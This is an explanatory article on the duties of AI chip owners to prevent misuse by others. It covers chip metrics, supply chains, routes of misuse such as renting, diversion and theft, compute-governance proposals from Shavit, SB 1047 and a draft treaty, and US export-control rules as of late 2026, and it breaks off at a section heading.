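# Duties of AI hardware owners to prevent misuse by others

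## What are AI chips, who controls them, and how can others misuse them?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, and many owners let other people use them, usually by renting them out over the internet. Customers can misuse the chips they rent, as can people who buy chips second-hand, steal them or hack into the machines. Lawmakers and researchers therefore ask what owners should have to do to prevent misuse, and whether owners should be held responsible if it happens anyway.

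The duties of AI hardware owners fall under compute (computing power) governance, the attempt to influence who develops and uses AI, and for what, through rules about AI chips and access to them. Its premise is that officials can detect, count and withhold chips because they are physical, while anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

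### Chips, clusters and how to measure them

Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers originally made to draw pictures on screens. Between about 2010 and 2012, researchers began using GPUs for neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. The H100, from the US company Nvidia, is the usual point of reference, although Nvidia has since released a more powerful generation, Blackwell. According to Nvidia, one H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can use up to 700 watts.

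Serious work usually needs more than one chip. Server builders mount four or eight H100s in a server, where each can exchange data with the others at 900 gigabytes a second, and data centres join many servers through fast network links. Chips that work together on one task in this way form a cluster. The chips must constantly pass partial results to each other, so a thousand H100s in a thousand separate offices could not do the same job at any useful speed. This is why clusters tend to sit in one place.

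Developers use chips to train AI models and to run them. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's numbers until its output fits a vast body of examples, which for a leading model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Running the finished model, known as inference, means using those numbers to answer requests. Each request takes very little computing, but a popular service receives enough of them to fill data centres. Someone who wants to misuse a powerful model would therefore need a cluster to build one, but might need only a single server to run an existing copy.

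Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single multiplication or addition. They measure the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. An H100 can reach about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A thousand H100s running at that speed for thirty days would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Real jobs perform fewer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

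Speed alone is an awkward measure for a regulator, because a chip gets through 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones and so has more than one speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), gets round this by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines total processing performance, or TPP, as follows:

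TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The TPP formula includes a 2 because the industry usually counts this as two operations. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 at 16 bits, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. BIS does not count this shortcut. *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, by the chip rental company Spheron, gives 989 trillion FLOP/s without sparsity, which is 494.5 MacTOPS. The TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824, and the 8-bit figures give almost the same result.

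The 2023 rule covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 at almost ten times the thresholds. That is consistent with the rule's lower threshold of 1,600, which applies to chips with a lot of computing power for their size.

### From the designer to the customer

An H100 chip can pass through many companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs it, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, and a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro mounts it in a server with seven others. The server goes to a distributor, then to a reseller, which sells it to a data-centre company. There are only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but there are many resellers, mostly small and scattered around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar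 and Grunewald, 2026) describes this chain and notes that some customers skip much of it by buying from a server builder or directly from Nvidia. The data-centre company rents the server to a customer, who may use it to sell a service to other customers. Nvidia has no contract with most of these companies and customers and may never learn who they are.

It can be unclear who the "owner" of an AI chip is. Suppose a leasing company takes out a bank loan to buy a server with eight AI chips and leases it to a cloud company. The cloud company keeps the server in somebody else's building and rents it by the hour to a software firm. Five parties now have some claim to the chips or some control over them.

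| Party | What it has | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Leasing company | Legal title | Set terms in the lease, take the server back |
| Landlord of the building | Physical possession | Control who enters, cut the power |
| Cloud company | Day-to-day control | Check customers, limit or close their accounts |
| Software firm (the tenant) | Use of the chips | Decide what runs on them and who else gets access |
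| Bank | A claim on the server if the loan goes unpaid | Attach conditions to the loan |

Strictly speaking, the leasing company is the owner and the cloud company is the operator. The cloud company is also a compute provider, meaning an owner or operator that rents out computing power, and it is in by far the best position to act. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that it can suspend an account, restrict the number of chips a customer gets, or refuse to run a model. The paper also notes that chips on a user's own premises are out of reach. A company that buys and houses its own servers has no provider that could take these steps.

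US export law also applies to people who do not own the chips. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use or service a controlled item while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that this creates risks for lenders and others who have never thought of themselves as exporters.

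### How third parties get the use of the chips

Renting is the simplest way to use somebody else's chips, and it is usually harmless, as when a start-up pays for them by the hour. But it also gives access to customers who are legally barred from buying the chips. In 2023 a commenter pointed out to BIS that Chinese users could send their work to computers in other countries, and BIS replied that it was also concerned about this. Companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, did rent capacity abroad, some of it in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The US rule it describes has restricted the practice since 19 November 2026. A military research institute, for example, could rent a cluster through a subsidiary with an innocent name and train a model to pick out targets in satellite images. Morgan Lewis reports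 that BIS warned in May 2025 that access to advanced chips for training could assist military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, though BIS did not cite a case.

A barred user can also get the hardware itself from someone who was allowed to have it. A weapons laboratory might have a trading company buy servers, supposedly for an office-software business, and ship them across a border, then use them to design a hypersonic missile. Diversion means moving chips to a place, person or use that export rules forbid. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, has faced claims that it illicitly shipped advanced Nvidia chips to China. The company says there is no evidence of such exports, and Singapore is investigating, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026).

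In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with ties to Super Micro over an alleged plot to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the allegations, the plotters replaced machines that had already left with dummy servers bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

Theft, like diversion, has become lucrative because AI hardware sells for much more on China's black market. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*, citing a WIRED investigation, reports that Nvidia's DGX B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States and more than $1.1 million on the black market in China. In two of the robberies, drivers disabled the escort vehicles and the trucks carrying the hardware drove on. Investigators suspect that the truck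 drivers were involved. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* puts the losses since June 2026 at more than $100 million, including copper wire and other equipment as well as chips. In one theft, a tracking app had apparently given false location data. Some experts suspect that stolen equipment goes to China, but nobody has publicly established where the individual shipments ended up. Anyone with such a server could run a freely downloadable model with its safeguards removed and produce millions of fraudulent messages, and no provider would have any record of the user.

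An intruder can use someone else's AI chips without physically taking them, by logging in with an administrator's stolen password or exploiting a flaw in the cloud company's software. Attackers often hijack cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. The same access would let them run a model that probes a power company's network for weak points, and the traffic would come from a reputable data centre.

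People can also misuse chips indirectly, by sending requests to a model that runs on them. A criminal might ask a hosted model to search widely used software for flaws and then use those flaws in a cyberattack. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this kind of search as an example of misuse that needs a lot of computing, but says the amount would probably not be unusual enough for a cloud company to notice. The firms that rent out training clusters often serve these requests too, so the same customer checks could in principle cover both, as *Beyond Training* (2026) argues.

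How an owner could have prevented misuse depends on the case. Checking identities helps against a dubious tenant but not against a hijacker, who uses an honest customer's account. Guards and good software security would help against thieves and intruders. If the owner is itself the smuggler, a duty to check its buyers does little unless someone else verifies that the owner still has the chips.

### Duties in advance and liability afterwards

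A government can require AI chip owners to take precautions before anything has gone wrong, such as checking customers, registering chips, securing sites or reporting suspicious use. For example, foreign data centres pre-approved under the US Data Center Validated End User scheme must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Under this kind of duty, an owner who skips a required customer check breaks the law even if the customer turns out to be harmless.

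Under liability law, the owner decides what precautions to take, and if harm follows, a court decides whether the owner should pay for it. The government also penalizes export violations after the fact, but it need not show that anyone was harmed. In July 2025 BIS settled with an exporter for $140 million over a series of violations. Morgan Lewis describes the penalty as the first of its kind to rest on the exporter's "reason to know" that it was breaking the rules, which includes being aware of a high probability that it was.

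That standard has elements of both approaches. Under US export law, Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a reseller sells their chips, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. But a company cannot avoid having "knowledge" by refusing to look. If it sees a warning sign, such as a rental company that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China, it has to inquire before it ships. The threat of a penalty thus creates a duty to check before shipping, though a vaguer one than a written list of checks would create.

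The choice between liability after harm and duties in advance depends a good deal on the type of harm. Liability costs careful owners of harmless businesses little, and it works fairly well when the victim can find the person responsible and that person can pay. It works badly if the culprit is a foreign army, if nobody can tell whose chips were used, or if the damage exceeds the owner's assets. Duties in advance can help in those cases, but they burden every customer and require collecting information about people who have done nothing wrong. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, would use it only against risks that justify control beforehand and would leave small-scale computing alone.

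## Why have compute-governance proposals placed duties on hardware owners?

Laws against misuse normally bind the person who does the misusing. Compute-governance proposals also bind the owner of the chips, who may have done nothing wrong, and the case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. The gravest misuse of AI takes a great deal of hardware.
2. Governments can see hardware, count it and withhold it.
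3. The owners of most of this hardware are few, and the law can reach them.
4. Owners can prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else can.

Sastry and colleagues make the main case for placing duties on hardware owners, concentrating on the hardware. The premise about cost comes from tort law, the law of compensation for harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, applies that premise to AI by comparing what a government gains and loses when it regulates chip makers, cloud companies, developers or users.

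### The case for binding owners

Frontier models, the most capable ones, owe much of their ability to the amount of computing used to train them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate that this amount grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a developer may now need 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model. A criminal group that wanted to train its own would need access to a very large cluster. Running a finished model takes far less computing, so this reason for placing duties on hardware owners applies much better to training a dangerous model than to using one.

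The premise that dangerous misuse requires a lot of hardware also weakens with time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 120 in four years at the slowest rate, or about three in two years at the fastest. The amount of hardware needed for dangerous misuse is therefore disputed. Sastry and colleagues also accept that some small, specialised models, such as military ones, could pose major risks.

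Chips are physical objects, so governments can see, count and withhold them. Sastry and colleagues add that the supply chain is extremely concentrated. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 percent and TSMC's share of advanced chip manufacturing at about 90 percent. The Dutch company ASML supplies all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use to print chips. A government could therefore start a list of the world's AI chips at a handful of factories.

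Smaller clusters are harder to detect. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites of about 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. This is a good argument for a duty to register, because a government can find the largest owners itself but needs the smaller ones to come forward.

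Sastry and colleagues think that governments could use these properties to monitor AI development, steer computing power towards beneficial work and enforce rules. Several of their example policies would place duties on owners. Cloud companies and developers would report how much computing they used for training, an international registry would record who held which chips, and software would monitor what customers run without exposing their data. For enforcement, chips might have physical limits on how fast they can exchange data, or a risky training run might need the consent of several parties. Sastry and colleagues disagree considerably among themselves about which of these ideas are desirable. They warn that such policies could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they want procedural safeguards and a regular review of which technologies the rules cover.

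Compute-governance proposals assume that hardware owners are few and within reach, which matters because the people who misuse AI may be abroad or anonymous. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that most developers train and deploy models on infrastructure run by Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and that the world's largest cloud companies are headquartered in the United States. Shavit (2023) observes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that data-centre operators buy most AI chips, and that such organisations can track their chips, report transfers and tolerate occasional inspections. Having few owners also makes an offender more likely to be caught, and Curl and Rozenshtein cite deterrence research finding that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity.

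The premise holds for most of the world's AI computing power but much less well for the many small owners of the rest, and such exceptions are becoming more common. Barnett warns that although most AI chips are in US data centres, the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Curl and Rozenshtein add that in markets that are easy to enter, rules that bind only established firms may send customers to less scrupulous ones.

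A basic principle of tort law is that liability should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party who could have prevented a harm most cheaply and effectively. Applied to AI, this principle favours placing duties on cloud companies rather than chip makers. Because cloud companies bill by use, they already measure GPU hours, operations and energy, and a regulator could use the same measurements. They can also cut off a customer at once, whereas a company placed on an export control list may go on working for some time with the chips it has. Rules for chip makers take effect before anyone knows what the chips will be used for, so export controls hold back medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development.

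Developers know more than cloud companies about what a model can do, and they can test it and build in safeguards. But a customer who rents a cluster to train a model is the developer, so a rule that relies on developers to police themselves provides no separate check against misuse.

Curl and Rozenshtein say that when a user intends the harm, the least-cost-avoider principle may point to the user, who chose to cause it, rather than to the cloud company. This is a serious problem for the case for owners' duties, because misuse is usually deliberate. The best answer is that when the user is a foreign intelligence service or a customer with a false name, the owner is the least-cost avoider among the people the law can reach. The argument gives much less reason to burden the owner when the customer is a known domestic company with money.

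Duties on owners can also burden others, and the total burden can be large even when the owner's share is small. Close tracking of what customers do could expose their trade secrets, such as training techniques. Curl and Rozenshtein worry that officials with the power to cut companies off from computing would use it against firms that the governing party disliked. Customers who wanted to avoid all this might move to providers in other countries.

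### Are chips like electric motors?

In 2024 the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng criticized SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of large AI models. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that it would be absurd to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb, so the law should regulate applications and not the general-purpose technology. Curl and Rozenshtein cite this objection alongside a similar one from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety is not a property of a model because whether an output is harmful depends on its context.

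Ng was writing about developers, but the comparison seems to fit chips even better, because they can do many more things than any one model. Shavit concedes much of the point, noting that training a model for the good of society takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two jobs differ at most in their code and data.

There are two main replies to the comparison with motor makers. First, a motor maker loses contact with the motor when it sells it, whereas a cloud company keeps its chips, charges by the hour and can stop the job, so it is more like a van hire firm that asks to see a driving licence. Second, a bomb does not require thousands of motors in one building, but a frontier model does require thousands of chips working together, so a rule can apply only to very large clusters.

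These replies support fairly modest duties, such as knowing who the customer is, keeping records and being able to stop a job, but they do not justify making an owner liable for whatever a customer does. They also do not help an owner tell which of its large customers plan to misuse its chips, since an honest laboratory may rent as many as a dishonest one. They fail almost completely where an owner has sold its chips outright, because a seller is in much the same position as the motor maker.

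To get around this problem, Shavit proposes checking what the chips have been used for. The precedent is nuclear power. Centrifuges of the same type can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, depending on how long they run and in what configuration. Governments kept nuclear power and made the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responsible for checking what countries were doing with it.

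### Inspections and licences for chips

Some of the proposals that followed would require owners to check other people, while others would require them to prove that their own chips had not been used for anything forbidden. Shavit's March 2023 proposal is of the second type and would apply to owners of large numbers of specialised AI chips, which in practice means data-centre operators.

Under this scheme, the firmware on each chip (its built-in control software) would interrupt work at random moments and copy the part of the model in the chip's memory to storage. It would also log a hash of that copy, a short code that would be practically impossible to match with different data. The owner would have to keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for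 signs of tampering and ask for the transcript that accounts for each hash. They would test the transcript by repeating short stretches of the training on an isolated cluster that both sides trusted, to keep the owner's secrets from leaking. Governments would also need a directory of who owned each chip, updated whenever a chip was resold or damaged.

Shavit calculates how many chips the inspectors would have to examine. If they inspect once in the time that a forbidden run takes, the formula is:

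s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q), where q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT))

Here s is the number of chips to inspect, p is the desired probability of catching the run, and q is the chance that an inspected chip reveals the run. H is the size of the forbidden run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip performs in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the owner has, so H/(aTC) is the share of the owner's chips that the run occupies. The other factor is the chance that a chip has taken at least one snapshot during the run, if it takes an average of f snapshots a day.

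Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and the limit is 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount Google used to train its PaLM model. Shavit assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. A run of that size would then occupy about 990 chips for 30 days, or 1 percent of the owner's stock. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of those 990 chips will hold at least one from the run, or about 0.94 percent of the owner's stock. For a 90 percent chance of catching the run, inspectors would have to examine about 244 chips a month, or nearly 3,000 a year. Larger runs are easier to catch, and Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to examine about 60 chips a year for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

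A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit can't show that the run exceeded it. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only of runs at least twice as large as the limit. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, about 230 inspectors could monitor for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

Shavit's proposal is less precise about penalties than about calculations. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, and would leave civil or criminal penalties to governments. Personal computers and small-scale training would be exempt. Shavit mainly has in mind a company that trains models on its own chips. A cloud company would have to get the transcripts from its customers, and so would need to know a good deal about what they were doing.

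Shavit acknowledges that there was no proven way to detect a fake transcript from a cheat willing to spend heavily on it. Chips also could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some would have to run without the logging firmware.

In 2023, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a post on the online forum LessWrong by an author who disclaims any background in policy, proposed a much blunter method. Data-centre chips would stop working unless they periodically received an authenticated signal from a regulator. Owners would need an auditable record of custody for each piece of hardware and would have to give auditors access to the machines on demand. If an owner lacked the record or refused access, the regulator would stop sending the signal.

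Cloud companies would run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone requesting more than a certain amount of computing, and the largest customers might be audited as if they owned the chips. The author expected little effect on small businesses. A company with 16 H100s could usually skip the audit required of one with 140,000. Companies would also file details of their large training runs and face something close to strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for misreporting the expected effects.

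A regulator can stop the signal without a trial, which makes the sanction quick, but it could shut down a lawful business by mistake before a judge had looked at the case. One commenter also objected that systems with sensitive or classified data often have no internet connection and so could not receive the signal. The commenter added that whoever controlled the signal could shut down any critical infrastructure that relied on the chips.

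Another commenter answered the point about isolated systems by proposing a cryptographically signed licence file that names a particular chip and an expiry date. The chip's owner could verify the file offline. But this doesn't remove the kill switch, because whoever signs the files can decline to renew them. The author suggested that US regulators would control the signal for American owners and that other countries could have their own agencies. That would be an improvement, but owners would still have to trust a government, though it would be their own instead of a foreign one.

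Al Ramiah and colleagues took up the licence idea in 2025 as one part of a "Compute Pause Button", a system to stop training runs above a certain size. They combined it with a global chip registry, custody records and know-your-customer checks on buyers. Governments would seize illicit chips and fine data centres that broke the rules.

### US reporting and identity rules

The US government started with a milder duty. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed as Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, required those who acquired or possessed large-scale computing clusters to report the clusters' existence, location and computing capacity to the government. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that the aim was to let policymakers see the physical infrastructure that companies were assembling for advanced AI.

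Possession alone triggered this duty, so an owner had to report even if it had no customers and no reason to suspect anyone. Once it had reported, it could carry on as before. The order set no fine of its own for owners who failed to report, so any penalty would have had to come from the statutes behind it. In September 2024 BIS proposed that cloud companies and their clients report on frontier AI development, including their cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The executive order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

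In January 2021, Trump issued Executive Order 13984, which called for identity checks on the foreign customers of US cloud companies. Biden's order later added reporting on AI, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. To prevent adversaries from using American infrastructure anonymously, the rule would have required cloud companies to verify and record who their foreign customers were, and to notify the government when those customers used large amounts of computing for AI. That same year, Lennart Heim and colleagues made a broader case for using compute providers as intermediaries in regulation.

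Because the rule was only proposed, no cloud company could be fined for ignoring it. Trump's repeal of Biden's order also removed part of the rule's basis. In March 2026, Curl and Rozenshtein still described the status of cloud identity checks as "in flux."

### California's SB 1047

The bill that Ng opposed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), included duties for compute providers. Section 22604 would have applied to anyone who operated a "computing cluster", defined as a set of machines that can train AI, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s if one counts operations on 16-bit numbers, but only half as many if one counts operations on 8-bit numbers. The bill did not specify which to use, so an operator with 60,000 H100s could have argued that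 it was exempt.

The duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model". Until 2027 this meant, in the main, a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. A cluster that only just met the definition would need at least eleven and a half days at full speed for a job of that size. The operator would have needed written policies for:

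- obtaining the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details
- assessing whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeating both steps each time, if the customer kept using that much computing
- keeping the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times
- keeping records for seven years and giving them to the state's Attorney General on request
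- shutting down promptly any resources that the customer was using to train or operate models

Section 22604 would mainly have helped investigators trace misuse after it happened. It did not require operators to turn anyone away, report suspicious customers without being asked, or use their power to shut down a job. To protect privacy, legislators also let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of information about individuals.

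Only the Attorney General could sue under these provisions. The civil penalty for an operator was at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, up to a total of $10 million for related violations. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. The maximum fine for a first violation was therefore less than the price of two chips, even for the owner of a cluster worth billions of dollars. The court could also have awarded damages or issued an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and either would probably have worried a large company more than the fine. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

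### Registering clusters and limiting sales

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, and want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) until it can be done safely. They regard preventing misuse as a further benefit. The treaty would bind states, led by the United States and China, and each state would have to impose the necessary obligations on hardware owners through its own laws.

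Within 120 days, every state would have to bring all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into facilities declared to an international technical body. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers, interconnections and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Before anyone moved AI chips, the state would have to give 14 days' notice and get the body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the body had certified its destruction.

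Two eight-chip H100 servers in the same building fall just within the limit, but a third would exceed it. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold to fit the treaty's limits on training. Sixteen H100s working on 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the point at which the treaty would subject a training run to monitoring. They would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, above which the treaty would ban training. The threshold is more than 6,000 times lower than the one in SB 1047, and it would cover university departments and medium-sized businesses as well as the largest companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters this small would be hard to find.

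Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned, but they would be monitored. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too onerous, since cloud customers already work this way. It might well be too onerous for a hospital that had bought its own servers so that patient records would never leave the building.

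The draft's penalties apply to states and range from extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware to economic sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, the seizure of clusters or military strikes. National law would determine how individual owners are punished. Scher and colleagues point to the legislation the United States passed to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, which would require it to pay compensation.

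Peter Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, takes a different approach in *The Closing Window* (August 2026), which is about how governments could keep the option of restraining AI later. The paper recommends that governments restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage those buyers to use the cloud instead, so that the hardware stays in a small number of large data centres that governments could track. It also recommends requiring new chips to prove their location in order to function. The paper sets out no sanctions for owners.

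If there are too many hardware owners for a government to supervise, Barnett's plan would help by reducing their number. But it would also give even more power to the largest cloud companies. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators. Under Barnett's plan, a government would depend on a few such companies to supervise everyone who needed AI chips, and it might find them hard to discipline.

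### The duties compared

In the table below, a dash means that the proposal contains no general duty of that kind for owners. Most proposals involve some form of record or report, but hardly any would make owners protect their chips and accounts against thieves and intruders. SB 1047 contained cybersecurity requirements, but they applied to model developers.

| Proposal | Register | Check customers | Keep records | Secure | Report | Be able to shut down |
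|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | Directory of chip owners | – | Transcripts of training runs | Against tampering with the chip's logs | Hashes of transcripts | – |
| *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, 2023 | – | Large cloud customers | Custody of each piece of hardware | – | Details of large training runs | Regulator can stop the chips |
| Executive Order 14110 (duty on clusters), 2023 | – | – | – | – | Existence, location and capacity of clusters | – |
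| Proposed US identity rule, 2024 | – | Foreign customers | Customers' identities | – | Large-scale AI use by foreign customers | – |
| SB 1047, section 22604, 2024 | – | Identity, payment, purpose and plans to train a large model | Seven years | – | To the Attorney General on request | Yes, for each large customer |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | – | Custody and destruction of chips | Declared and monitored sites | Transfers, 14 days ahead | Training must pause on order |
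| Barnett, 2026 | Governments locate stockpiles | – | – | – | AI developers declare their hardware | New chips stop without proof of location |

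## What does the law now require of hardware owners?

As of December 2026, US export control is the main law binding hardware owners, and it also applies to chips in other countries. It limits who may have AI chips and, since 19 November 2026, who may use large numbers of them remotely, but it imposes no general duty to stop people misusing them. A data-centre company in Germany or Malaysia may now need the US government's permission to keep serving one of its customers. SB 1047, the proposed US identity rule and the draft treaty never bound any hardware owner.

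### What the export rules control

Goods covered by the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) stay covered after they leave the United States. An export sends an item out of the country, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) changes who uses the item, or what they use it for, within a single foreign country. A Frankfurt company that sells old servers to a buyer in Dubai is reexporting them, and selling them to a neighbour in Frankfurt is an in-country transfer. Either sale can break US law even if no American takes part.

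BIS controls advanced AI chips under the code 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. The rules also cover related software and technology. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, so US law can apply to a chip made in Taiwan and sold to a German. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the chip stays under the EAR when a foreign manufacturer builds it into a board or server.

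BIS lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it and what else the recipient does. For an H100 going to a data centre in Germany, the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement. Whether the exporter needs a licence therefore depends on who the recipient is and what it will do with the chip, which often only the owner can know.

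### "Knowledge" and red flags

Many duties under the EAR apply only to a person with "knowledge", which includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. That was enough in the $140 million settlement of 2025. BIS can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregarded the facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more. For example, if a cloud customer lists a mailbox in Singapore as its head office but its engineers and bank are in Beijing, the cloud company could not easily claim that it didn't know who the parent was.

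"Red flag" is BIS's term for a warning sign that requires a company to inquire before it ships. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Other red flags include a buyer who offers cash for something very expensive, a buyer who declines routine installation, and a freight company listed as the final destination. Some apply directly to AI hardware, such as an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, or a request to service a machine that probably reached its current location without the required licence.

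A company that has asked a customer about a red flag must evaluate the answers. If they explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the company must either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application. Where there is no red flag, a company may normally rely on what a customer says without verifying it, unless the EAR expressly require verification.

Under the heading "Do not self-blind", BIS's guidance explains the ban on deliberately avoiding information. A firm may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the product is for, and a policy of avoiding bad news usually leads to a harsher penalty. BIS may also treat one employee's knowledge as the firm's. If a support engineer at a cloud company learns that a tenant is training models for a firm in Shanghai, the company cannot use the engineer's failure to report it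 as an excuse.

### How renting came under the rules

For years this system barely covered renting out computing capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advised that providing such capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit anything controlled to the user. In October 2023 BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but the rule did not expressly cover a Chinese company that only rented the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies then built data centres in nearby countries to supply China with computing, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips.

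The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was much broader. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the weights (the adjustable numbers) of some advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025, under President Trump, that it would not enforce the rule. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that companies with headquarters in restricted countries needed a licence for the chips wherever they were. It added that bona fide data-centre operators need not stop ongoing use because of that guidance "until further notice", according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

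BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) then formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, restricted renting directly, and abolished the Data Center Validated End User scheme for pre-approved foreign data centres. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

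### What triggers the new licence requirement

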